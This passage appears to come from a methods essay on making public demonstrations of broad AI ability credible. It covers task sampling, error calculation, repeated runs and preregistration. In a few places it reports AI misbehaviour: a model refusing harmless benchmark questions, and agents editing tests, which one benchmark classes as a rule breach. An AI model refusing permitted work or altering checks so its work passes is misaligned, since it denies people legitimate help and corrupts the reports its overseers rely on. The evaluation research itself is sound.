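A small organisation can make its own frame by listing the work it does regularly. The research group Epoch AI listed its own jobs, which include graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. A frame like this only supports a claim about one workplace, but the people who work there know exactly what each task involves and what a good result looks like.

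### A contest of events

Murray Campbell, who helped to build Deep Blue, later co-wrote *I-athlon* (Adams, Banavar and Campbell, 2016), which proposes a test that no chess computer could win. The test is modelled on the Olympic decathlon. Decathletes often lose individual events to specialists, but the one with the highest total over ten events is called the world's greatest athlete. Narrow programs could likewise enter and win events in the I-athlon, but the overall prize would go to the best all-rounder.

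One proposal for a test made up of many events sets out five principles. Each event should test a small number of abilities together. All events should share one scale, with four levels for human proficiency and a fifth for superhuman performance. Computers should generate the tests and score them, with as little human involvement as possible. The total score should matter more than any single result. The proposal describes 21 candidate events, including understanding diagrams, translation, common-sense physics, teamwork and controlling a body in a virtual world. In one event, the computer shuffles the frames of a video and the contestant has to put them back in order, which can be made harder by blurring the frames.

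A big advantage of generating the tests by computer is that every contestant can face tasks that did not exist the day before. The generator starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same tests, so others can reproduce them. The disadvantage is that the tests can include only tasks that a computer can both invent and mark. "Imagination" is among the 21 events, but it is hard to see how a program would mark a story for richness.

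The principle about combining abilities guards against what Adams and colleagues call a switch system. Suppose a contest has separate events for chess, translation and naming objects in photographs. Somebody could connect a chess program, a translation program and an image classifier to a simple switch that reads the name of the event and starts the right program. This system could win all three events without having any general ability. It would fail if given a photograph of a chessboard with a question in Portuguese about the best move, because that task needs all three programs to work together and the switch isn't programmed to coordinate them. Adams and colleagues also suggest using the result of one event as the input for the next.

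Switching between specialised modules may not always be cheating. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system with all its built-in tools and modules, partly because outsiders often cannot separate them, and note that the human brain has specialised modules too. The chess contraption is disqualified because it can't do anything its builders did not prepare for. Combined tasks expose this limitation only if the builders do not know the combinations in advance. Ten abilities can be combined in 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so a random draw of combinations is much harder to prepare for than ten events announced in advance.

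### Tasks set by other people

Demonstrators can also let someone else choose the tasks. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes a "Turing-AGI Test", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. A judge designs several days of work for a contestant, either a machine or a skilled person, to do on a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as Zoom. The contestant might train as a call-centre operator and then take real calls, with feedback along the way, but learns nothing about the work beforehand. The machine passes if it does the work as well as the skilled person.

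Like Kapoor and colleagues, Ng objects that developers can tune their models to fixed test sets, and he adds that any such set covers only a small part of intelligence. His test also covers skills that the paid-work benchmarks leave out. Operators must learn on the job and talk to strangers, and neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index includes conversation.

A judge who sets one job learns only how well the system does that job. A system that passes as a call-centre operator might be hopeless at planning a warehouse. A public demonstration would need several judges from different lines of work who do not confer, and at least one of them should be a sceptic. The result would depend heavily on the choice of judges. If every judge proposes ten jobs and the organisers draw two from each list, no judge can decide the outcome by choosing one very easy or very hard job.

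A list that a believer and a sceptic have agreed on avoids some of these problems. In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on how many of ten tasks AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it can't. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering an unfamiliar video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, so neither could easily dismiss the result later.

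They also considered switch systems. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but they allow some tailoring because people also need practice before they can write a good screenplay. They suggest a limit of about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. Anyone who runs a demonstration with the same limit should tell the audience that it is generous.

The list is lopsided as a frame, since six of the ten tasks are about stories or long pieces of prose and none involves a spreadsheet or a drawing. The bet also leaves out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because the two men did not want it to depend on progress in robotics. Several tasks require exceptional skill more than versatility. One reader commented that hardly any people could write a Pulitzer-calibre book, so Brundage might lose the bet even if a system were as versatile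 as most adults.

### Whether any frame is fair

No list of abilities to test is neutral. Every list reflects somebody's opinion about what matters, so "broad ability" only means ability that is broad according to that list. Hendrycks and colleagues include mathematics and speed among their ten abilities, while Burnell and colleagues include neither, though they want evaluators to measure speed separately. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, sort tests of agents under five quite different headings, including autonomy and consistency over time. Nobody has shown that any one of these lists is the right one.

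Still, publishing the frame lets people argue with the choice of tasks instead of just being suspicious of it. After Marcus and Brundage published their bet, the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the tenth task, which was to turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus and Brundage then narrowed the task to proofs that build on mathematics already available in that form, and required success on each of 20 papers from different areas. If the demonstrators also publish the results for each task family separately, a critic who dislikes the weights can apply different ones and see whether the conclusion still holds.

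Drawing tasks from a list answers the charge of selection bias only if the company chooses the list before it sees any results. Otherwise it could run its system on tasks from five reasonable lists and publish only the most flattering results, which is selection bias again on a larger scale. The choice is easier to defend if somebody else made the list for another purpose, as with the Labor Department's descriptions of occupations. Publishing the list before the first run is better still.

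For most public demonstrations, drawing tasks from paid work is probably best, because viewers know what an accountant does and it is clear which tasks count as paid work. A list of human abilities is better for finding unexpected weaknesses, and tasks from outside judges are better for persuading people who distrust the demonstrator. A team can also draw most tasks from a list of occupations and let judges choose a few.

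### Mixing tasks within the frame

Even a broad frame can produce tasks that are too similar. The tasks drawn from twenty occupations could all be two-page reports, which would show the audience only that the system can write reports. The families therefore need a mixture of easy and hard tasks, short and long ones, and ones that a computer can mark and ones that need human judgement. The table shows an invented mixture for office work.

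| | A computer can check it | A person has to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Short and easy for most people | Add up a page of receipts | Write a polite reminder about an unpaid bill |
| Short and hard | Find the error in a tax formula | Spot the weakest argument in a contract dispute |
| Long and easy | Copy 300 paper forms into a spreadsheet | Pick 50 photographs for a company's anniversary album |
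| Long and hard | Reconcile two firms' accounts for a year | Plan a conference and win over a reluctant speaker |

The set should include easy tasks because viewers who see AI succeed at a hard one will assume it can do the easy ones too. The table should list length separately because it is a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models succeeded no less often on projects that had taken people longer. The models could not transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. In some fields, including coding, longer tasks do tend to be harder for AI, so a demonstration with only coding tasks could easily mislead viewers about long tasks in other fields.

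Demonstrators will be strongly tempted to choose tasks that a computer can check, because these are easy to grade and the results are hard to dispute. The I-athlon's designers wanted as many of these tasks as possible. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests professional work in 55 sub-industries but requires verifiable outcomes. The leading system, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of its 122 public tasks.

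*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If this is right, using only verifiable tasks introduces a large bias, even if they are drawn at random. Suppose a system succeeds on 90% of verifiable tasks and 50% of open-ended ones, and the work it is meant to do is split evenly between the two. A demonstration using only verifiable tasks would report a 90% success rate, when the true rate is 70%. This error would grow as the gap widened. The proportion of open-ended tasks should therefore match their proportion in the work the claim covers, even though grading them costs much more.

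The tasks should also use different kinds of input and output. A system that reads contracts well may misread a floor plan. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the 2025 version of GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing but only four out of ten for vision. A set for office work might include a scanned form, a recorded meeting, a chart with a missing label and a short video to edit.

Physical work is the largest gap in nearly all of these frames. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, which take up 34% of working hours, though mostly in limited settings. They can do much of the work of driving and warehouse jobs but little of nursing or general repair. They compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. A demonstrator could include a robot that sorts parcels, but it would probably be a separate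 system from the one that writes the reports, and ten minutes in a tidy laboratory would be weak evidence of how it would perform in a real warehouse. Most teams will do better to leave physical work out and add the words "on a computer" to the claim itself, because an audience that has watched a system do twenty different jobs is unlikely to notice that none of them was physical.

### Drawing, checking and replacing the tasks

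Suppose the frame is now 20 families of office work with five tasks in each. Drawing 20 tasks at random from the full list of 100 would miss about six families on average, because each family has a 32% chance of having no task drawn. Drawing one task from each family also gives 20 tasks, and it covers every family. Drawing within families is better whatever the total number of tasks. If some families matter more, the team can give them greater weight in the average, as long as it publishes the weights first.

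Demonstrators should draw the tasks in a way that they can't influence and outsiders can repeat. They can number the tasks, publish the list or deposit it with a trusted outsider, and announce that next Saturday's national lottery numbers will be the seed for a named random-number program. Anyone with the list can then run the program and get the same tasks. This procedure adds credibility, takes an afternoon and costs nothing.

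Neither of the main paid-work benchmarks goes this far. Patwardhan and colleagues and Mazeika and colleagues chose their occupations and categories by published rules, but the tasks within each were ones that professionals chose to write or were willing to sell. Freelancers may prefer to sell work that came out well or that contained nothing confidential. This selection is a modest concern for a benchmark with hundreds of tasks from hundreds of people, but a serious one for a demonstration with 20 tasks written by the company's own staff.

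Demonstrators should then check the drawn tasks for gaps, most simply by putting them in a table like the one above and looking for empty cells. Chance can easily produce a set with no long open-ended task. If a cell is empty, they should draw an extra task at random from the candidates that fit it, because swapping tasks by hand would let their favourites back in. Mazeika and colleagues also compared their projects with a random sample of jobs on Upwork, the market they were meant to represent, and found that completion times matched. But their projects covered only 23 of the 43 categories they had judged eligible, so an average across the projects doesn't measure performance in the other 20. Demonstrators should name any task family that ends up with no tasks.

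Some gaps come from the choice of occupations, and other people can fill those later. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval lacked, including bioinformatics scientists and purchasing managers. The new tasks are also longer, taking experts a median of 4 hours, compared with 2.34 for GDPval's public tasks, and they have a median of six reference files instead of one. They are not a proportional sample of the economy, and *Joules-to-GDP* excludes them from its main results, but anyone who thought GDPval too narrow can now test whether the extra occupations change the results.

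The last step is to check for contamination, where a task or its answer is in the system's training data or in sources it can look up. A contaminated task may test little more than recall. OpenAI published 220 of the GDPval tasks in 2025, so any model trained since then may have been trained on them. A demonstrator who wants tasks that are new to the system should not take them straight from that list. Mazeika and colleagues kept 230 of their 240 projects private and made sure a web search would not find the briefs. Where parts of the finished work were online, they blocked the websites.

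Demonstrators can do a small version of this by searching for each task's wording and its answer. If either turns up, they can change the names, numbers and files until the old answer is no longer correct. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest testing systems on rephrased questions or similar but distinct ones. A large drop in the score after a small change is good evidence that the system had memorised the original. Searching won't catch everything, because nobody outside the company can inspect most training data, so tasks written after the model's release are the safest.

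When a task can't be repaired, the team should replace it with the next task from the same family in the random order. The team should make all replacements before the first run and publish each discarded task with the reason. Otherwise, the team may start labelling badly worded tasks "contaminated", and failures will start to disappear from the results.

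## How many tasks, how different and how often repeated

Once demonstrators have a fair way to draw tasks, they must decide how to divide a fixed budget among more tasks, more task families and more runs of each task. For a claim about typical performance, adding families usually reduces error the most, and repeating the same task reduces it the least. A claim about consistency, however, requires repeated runs and close variants of each task.

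### The error of a success rate

A measured success rate can be too high because the demonstrators happened to draw easy task families, or easy tasks within the families they drew. We can calculate how much each kind of luck could affect the rate.

Let *B* be the variance between families, which is the average squared distance of the families' success rates from their mean. If the demonstrators draw *F* families at random, luck with families adds *B*/*F* to the squared error. Let *W* be the variance of single results around the success rate of their own family. With *k* tasks from each family there are *Fk* results, so luck with tasks adds *W*/(*Fk*). The two kinds of luck are independent, so their contributions add up:

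SE² = *B*/*F* + *W*/(*Fk*)

SE is the standard error, roughly how much the measured rate typically differs from the true rate for the whole frame. Adding tasks within the same families shrinks only the *W* part, while adding families shrinks both parts.

Suppose the true success rate is 70% and the family rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, so that many families have rates between 45% and 95%. Then *B* is 0.25², or 0.0625. The total variance of a pass-or-fail result is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which leaves 0.1475 for *W*. If the demonstrators take 60 tasks from a single family, SE² is 0.0625 + 0.1475/60, and the standard error is about 25 points. If they spread the 60 tasks over ten families, the standard error falls to 9 points, and with thirty families it falls to 7 points.

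The 25-point spread is an assumption, so the table also gives the standard error, in percentage points, for families that are more alike and less alike.

| How the 60 tasks are spread | Family rates vary by 10 points | By 25 points | By 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 family, 60 tasks | 12 | 25 | 40 |
| 10 families, 6 tasks each | 7 | 9 | 13 |
| 30 families, 2 tasks each | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 60 families, 1 task each | 6 | 6 | 6 |

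The bottom row is the same throughout, so a team that doesn't know how much its families differ can protect itself by using as many families as possible. Adding tasks to each family is a poor substitute. Even with unlimited tasks in each of ten families, the error in the 25-point case would be 8 points, more than with 60 tasks spread over thirty families.

The task families have to be different. A team gains almost nothing by splitting "tax forms" into thirty families, one for each nearly identical form, because a system that can't do one probably can't do the others.

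One task per family isn't always the cheapest design, since each new family may need its own specialist to write and grade the tasks. For a given budget, the error is smallest when *k*, the number of tasks per family, is about √(*cW*/*B*), where *c* is the cost of setting up a family divided by the cost of adding a task. In the example, if setting up a new family costs as much as adding four tasks, the best *k* is three.

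### Calculating the error from real results

The usual formula for the error of a percentage, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), treats all *n* tasks as independent. For 60 tasks and a 70% success rate, it gives an error of 6 percentage points, even if all the tasks come from the same family and the real error is 25 points. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a correction from survey research called the design effect, 1 + *ρ*(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of tasks in each group and *ρ* is the share of total variance that lies between groups. In the example, *ρ* is 0.30, so 60 tasks from one family give about as much information as three independent tasks, while 60 tasks spread over thirty families give about as much as 46.

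Professional evaluators can get this wrong too. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recalculated the standard errors for some well-known tests in which several questions share a passage of text or are translations of each other. Accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by only a tenth on another test. Evaluators therefore need to do the calculation to know how much grouping matters for a given test.

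Demonstrators with equal numbers of tasks per family can calculate the standard error of the overall success rate in a spreadsheet. They take the standard deviation of the families' success rates and divide it by √*F*, where *F* is the number of families. The result already includes chance variation both between and within families. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles less regular designs by resampling whole groups of tasks.

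With few families, even this error is a rough estimate and tends to be too small. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, a statistical test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) objects to the standard error bars for any evaluation with fewer than a few hundred data points. For grouped questions, it prefers a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate.

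Few public demonstrations will have 50 families, but using wider margins is a simple partial remedy. For a 95% range, statisticians normally multiply the standard error by 1.96, but with ten families the right multiplier is 2.26. The result of the ten-family demonstration above would then be 70%, give or take 21 points, and the result of the thirty-family one would be 70%, give or take 14. These margins are wider than most audiences would guess from 60 tasks, and neither design can reliably distinguish a system that scores 65% from one that scores 75%.

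### Claims about a fixed list

*B* belongs in the formula only if the claim extends beyond the families the demonstrators tested. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Evaluators often publish one number without deciding which of the two it estimates.

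The invented claim about office work in the first section covers 20 kinds of work on a published list. If demonstrators test every kind, they are not sampling families, so *B* drops out. With the variances from the example, the standard error is then 9 points with one task of each kind and 4 points with five. If they instead use the same results to claim that the system is good at "office work", treating the 20 kinds as a sample of it, the standard errors are 10 and 7 points.

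The office-work claim also sets a minimum for each kind of work, and testing this takes many more tasks than estimating an average. Suppose a system succeeds on exactly 70% of tasks of every kind, and the demonstrators draw five tasks of each. It has an 84% chance of passing at least half of the tasks of any one kind, but only a 3% chance of doing so for all 20 kinds, so a good system would almost certainly fail the test through bad luck. With 20 tasks of each kind, 400 in all, its chance of passing would still be only 71%.

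A team that can run only five tasks of each kind should set a lower bar, such as at least one success in each kind. The 70% system would clear this bar 95% of the time, and a system that could not do one kind of work at all would never clear it. But a system that succeeds only 30% of the time on one kind of work would usually clear it too, so the team should not describe passing as proof of competence in all 20 kinds.

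### Ten successes out of ten

Ten successes in ten tries rule out only failure rates above 26%, at the customary 95% level of confidence. If a system fails on a share *q* of tasks, the chance of ten independent successes is (1 − *q*)¹⁰, which is still 5% when *q* is 26%. A perfect record can seem to have no margin of error because the results have no variation from which to calculate one.

This limit falls slowly as a perfect record gets longer. It is about 10% after 30 successes in a row, 5% after 59 and 1% after 299. One failure in ten tries raises it to 39%.

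How the demonstrators chose the tasks determines which tasks the limit on the failure rate covers. If they drew ten tasks at random, each from a different randomly drawn family, the limit applies to the whole sampling frame. If they drew ten random tasks about tax forms, it applies only to tax forms, and if they ran one task ten times, it applies only to that task. If they picked the ten tasks because they expected the AI to succeed at them, the calculation does not apply.

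### Spreading tasks to rank models

The largest recent study of breadth in agent tests is about how to rank models, a related problem. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed nearly 31,000 runs on 22 benchmarks, nine from one public leaderboard and 13 from another collection. They estimated how much of the variation in results came from the model, the task, the scaffold, the benchmark, and combinations of these, such as a model that does unusually well in one scaffold.

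They define reliability as the variance due to lasting differences between models, divided by that variance plus noise. A reliability of 1 would mean that the ranking reflects only lasting differences. Their expression for the noise has a familiar shape:

noise = *S* + *D*/*n* + *T*/*N*

Here *n* is the number of benchmarks and *N* is the total number of tasks. *S* comes from models suiting some scaffolds better than others, *D* from models doing relatively well on some benchmarks and badly on others, and *T* from individual tasks. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over more benchmarks shrinks only *D*/*n*, while adding tasks to the same benchmarks shrinks only *T*/*N*.

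Pooling the nine leaderboard benchmarks is projected to raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75 without adding any tasks. Adding unlimited similar tasks within one benchmark would raise it by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests the use of websites, adding such tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

Pooling can also save money. Running the full set of nine benchmarks cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144, their headline saving of 83%, and give a reliability of about 0.71. They estimate that reliability comparable to the full set would cost about $19,000, so a saving of roughly 60% is the fairer comparison. Both figures are projections from a statistical model and assume that added benchmarks are about as informative as the existing ones, so not every added benchmark would bring the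 same benefit.

The result supports using a broad range of tasks, but we can't transfer its numbers to a demonstration of one system. If every task in a family is equally hard for all models, the family lowers each model's success rate without changing their ranking. The formula for a success rate therefore has to include differences in difficulty that cancel out in a ranking. Hardy and colleagues also found that scores were much less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

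The results also depend on what is being ranked. Within single benchmarks, rankings of complete systems (model plus scaffold) had a reliability between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the models alone had a reliability between 0.15 and 0.84. A demonstration that uses one scaffold therefore supports a claim about that system, and demonstrators who want to credit the model need to try it in several scaffolds.

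Four benchmarks may be too few even to estimate how reliable a broad score is. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and in three scaffolds, producing 60,112 graded results. The estimated reliability of a combined safety score was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, so the score could be anywhere from useless to very reliable. In a separate experiment, changing questions from multiple choice to open-ended shifted results by about 5 to 20 points on several tests, though different grading methods may explain part of the shift. This finding supports Burnell and colleagues' advice to use several formats.

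### Whether breadth is redundant

Somebody could object that this variety is unnecessary because AI models' scores on different tasks are correlated. If the models that are best at mathematics are also best at coding and office work, a mathematics test might be enough to show how good a model is at everything.

This objection rests on a real pattern. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort, that had scores on all twelve benchmarks studied. Four of those benchmarks imitate paid work or tool use. A single component, or weighted combination of the twelve scores, accounts for 79.4% of the variance.

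Zhu also tested whether one number was enough to predict scores on a benchmark left out of the analysis. For the four work-related benchmarks, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, while three separate factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but clearly above zero with the linear methods that predicted best, and it also appeared on seven of the other eight benchmarks. The simple average did better with methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well. So one number captures most of the differences between models, but there is decent but not conclusive evidence that it misses something useful.

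Much of what Zhu's main factor captures may be progress over time, since newer models tend to be better at everything and the factor closely follows release date. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a similar pattern with model size in 4,395 open models tested on 19 kinds of reasoning task. One factor explained 72% of the shared variance, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Controlling for size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

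Kearns then fitted a model that allows for size and for the S-shaped way in which scores rise with it. The dominant factor split into two, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variance. The split was almost identical when the model kept the S-shape but left out size, so the shape of the curve seems to explain the split better than size does. The number of abilities researchers find evidently depends a good deal on their statistical choices.

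The objection fails for a simpler reason, which would hold even if a single factor explained everything. A correlation across models shows that models which are better at one thing are better at another. It does not show that any one model is equally good at both. Consider three invented systems:

| | School arithmetic | Reading floor plans |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 95% | 40% |
| System B | 85% | 30% |
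| System C | 75% | 20% |

The two columns are perfectly correlated, and one component explains all the variance. Yet every system scores 55 points lower on floor plans than on arithmetic, so an audience that saw only System A's arithmetic would badly overestimate the system. Analyses such as Zhu's can't detect this gap because they first rescale every benchmark to have the same average, which removes the differences between task families that determine *B* in the error formula.

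In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) points out that general intelligence in psychology describes correlations between abilities, whereas public claims about general AI usually mean something closer to the number of abilities. Krakauer also found that the main component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 64% when reasoning models arrived, which might mean that models are becoming more specialised. But the first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, far too few to settle the question.

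*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a clear general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks. But in the same study, some leading models of the time also played a memory game in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 0.41 out of 1 on the easy picture version, while people scored about 0.96. The model's scores also varied widely across three identical runs.

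The general factor is useful for planning. If other models with similar overall scores all do poorly on floor plans, the demonstrators have good reason to include floor plans and to expect poor results. They still have to run the tasks to find out how their own system does.

### Running the same task again

A model can give different answers to the same question, so the result of a single run depends partly on luck. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions. Averaging several runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

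The benefit of repeats therefore diminishes quickly. Miller considers a case in which a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Running each question twice cuts the squared error by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

In a demonstration with several families, repeats help even less. Suppose a design has thirty families with two tasks in each, and half of *W* comes from differences between tasks and half from chance variation between runs. Running every task three times instead of once raises the total from 60 runs to 180, but lowers the standard error only from 6.7 to 6.1 points. If the demonstrators instead used the 180 runs on ninety families with two tasks in each, the error would fall to 3.9. Writing new tasks takes more work than rerunning old ones, so the comparison favors new families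 a little, but the difference is large.

Repeating questions helps more in some task families than in others. NIST describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, results on the table questions varied less between runs of the same question but more from one question to the next. A team with a few spare runs would therefore learn more by repeating logic questions and adding new table questions.

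Repeated runs are also more useful when two systems do the same tasks. The systems tend to do badly on the same questions, so comparing them cancels out much of the data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Wang found that in such comparisons prediction noise, the variation between runs on the same question, is usually larger than data noise, and averaging several runs can make much smaller differences detectable.

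Repeated runs of a task do not count as new tasks, so twenty tasks run three times each are still twenty tasks. Demonstrators should average the three runs of each task and then calculate the error from those twenty averages.

Miller also advises against trying to avoid the problem by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words. Suppose a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. With the randomness removed, it would always get the first right and the second wrong. Its answers would look steadier, but its average score would still be 50%, and the audience would be seeing the model at a setting most people don't use.

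### Being right every time

A claim of consistency requires repeated trials. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests consistency with questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of its 136 question families has an original and three variants that change details such as the names, the order or the layout. Eighteen models answered each of the 544 questions six times.

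From the six answers to each question, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four picked at random would all be right. One wrong answer in six reduces this chance to a third, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four answers avoid it. They then multiplied the chances for the four questions in a family to get the probability of 16 right answers out of 16.

The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. The differences between models were much larger on this stricter measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the stricter one, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

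If mistakes were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 in a row only 61% of the time. The leaders did much better because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six runs, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

Because of this clustering, writing three variants of a question is a better way to find failures than running the original three more times. Among the top twelve models, 61% to 85% of the families with any mistakes had them all on one of the four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 runs of that variant, but only 11 in 324 runs of the other three questions. A demonstrator who repeated just one of those other questions would probably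 have concluded that the models could do the task reliably.

How much a model reasons before answering can also determine whether it looks consistent. When Kelly and colleagues switched Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort, its score on the stricter measure fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on questions about images. Demonstrators should keep the effort setting constant, along with the model and scaffold, and shouldn't expect more reasoning to correct visual mistakes.

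Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one of several earlier models fail, so the test concentrates on weak spots and the 86% is not an estimate of how reliable these models are in everyday use. It also doesn't show that the models are less reliable than people. People working without a calculator or the internet got 91% of the original questions right on a single try, even though the researchers had dropped any question that fewer than three of four people could solve. These people didn't answer the variants or repeat the test, so we don't know how often a person would get all 16 right.

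A public demonstration can include a small version of this test alongside its main tasks. Ten easy tasks, each with three variants and four runs per question, make 160 short runs. Results are counted by family (a task and its variants), so 160 successes count as ten out of ten, and up to 26% of such families could still contain a failure. To lower that limit to 10%, the demonstrators would need thirty families with no failures.

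## Running the tasks under rules fixed in advance

A fair draw settles which tasks the system will do, but demonstrators still make dozens of smaller choices that can turn a failure into a success. They choose the model's settings, word its instructions, and decide how long to wait and whether to repeat a bad run. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to let an arbitrary number sway an estimate, varying details such as the model, the instructions and the treatment of outliers. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some none and some the reverse, so a researcher who reported only a few of them could have supported any of the three conclusions.

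Researchers who preregister a study publish their methods and expectations before they collect any data. Medical researchers have long done this for clinical trials, and many psychologists took it up after other teams failed to replicate well-known findings. Vaccaro wants the same for experiments on AI agents. Horton and colleagues object that they can't see the point of preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap runs make selective reporting worse, because researchers can try variants until one works and leave no trace of the others. That seems right for a demonstration made of short tasks. Carlini's compiler needed preregistration less, since few people can afford to repeat a $20,000 run until they like the result.

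### What to write down

The table lists nine things to settle and publish before the first run, with invented examples.

| What to fix | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Model version, reasoning effort, scaffold and full text of the instructions | A provider can change a model without changing its name |
| One system for every task | No changes after the draw, except repairs that apply to all tasks | Tuning for each task produces a row of specialists |
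| Tools and internet | A browser, Python and email, with every visited page in the log | A system that can search may find an answer instead of working it out |
| Time and money | Six hours and $50 per task | Bigger budgets often buy better results |
| Attempts | One run per task, and every run counts | Unreported retries make a weak system look strong |
| Interventions | Logins, checks for human users and crashed software, but no advice | Viewers need to tell the system's work from its helpers' work |
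| Success | A written standard for each task, with named kinds of failure | Nobody can later promote a failure to a partial success |
| Stopping | After all 40 tasks, whatever the score | A team that may stop early will be tempted to stop while it is ahead |
| Predictions | Forecasts for each task family from believers and sceptics | Nobody can say afterwards that the result was obvious |

The rule about one system should allow some repairs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a shadow evaluation, in which agents work on unpublished research questions and the questions' original authors grade the results. They changed the scaffold only in ways that would help with machine-learning research in general, not just with one question. For a demonstration of broad ability, a repair is fair if it would apply to every task on the list.

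Demonstrators should also report how much of the budget each run used, because the limits alone don't show whether they cut a run short. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent $3,000 for running the model and six days to work. Two agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than half the money unspent, while one using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran out of money in just over two days.

Success criteria often need more categories than *pass* and *fail*. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), a small test of agents that rebuild existing apps, sorts each run into one of four outcomes that the author defined beforehand: a clean success, a breach of the rules such as editing the tests, an honest stop because a password was missing, or a long pursuit of the wrong cause. The author gave the last outcome its own category so that such failures couldn't be recorded as a vague "partial" result.

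A stopping rule can greatly affect the chance of reporting a high success rate. Suppose a system succeeds on half of all tasks and its makers hope to report at least 80%. Their chance of doing so is about 5% if they must run ten tasks, but about 20% if they may also stop after five when at least four have succeeded.

Plans sometimes have to change. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a series of runs by research agents. After seeing three results, the researchers decided to count an earlier pilot as the first run, which added a result they already knew and ended the series one run early. They reported this as a deviation from their plan, so readers can allow for it.

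Teams will be most tempted to skip the predictions entry. Kirgis and colleagues collected forecasts from twelve coauthors before their runs. The median forecast was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept" and a 60% chance that the agents would produce minor findings of interest to the original authors. The agents produced such findings but not an acceptable paper. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix, but the agents completed all the engineering except for one bug in the scaffold that a person had to repair.

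A demonstration with twenty task families gives twenty outcomes to compare with what people expected, while a single outcome can't show whether 30% was a good forecast. Some forecasters should disagree with the organisers. Kirgis and colleagues admit that several of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and that this could have affected how they designed the test and interpreted the results.

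*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, asks evaluators to register all this publicly after building the test and before running it. A public registry such as OSF Registries timestamps the document.

### An app in the App Store

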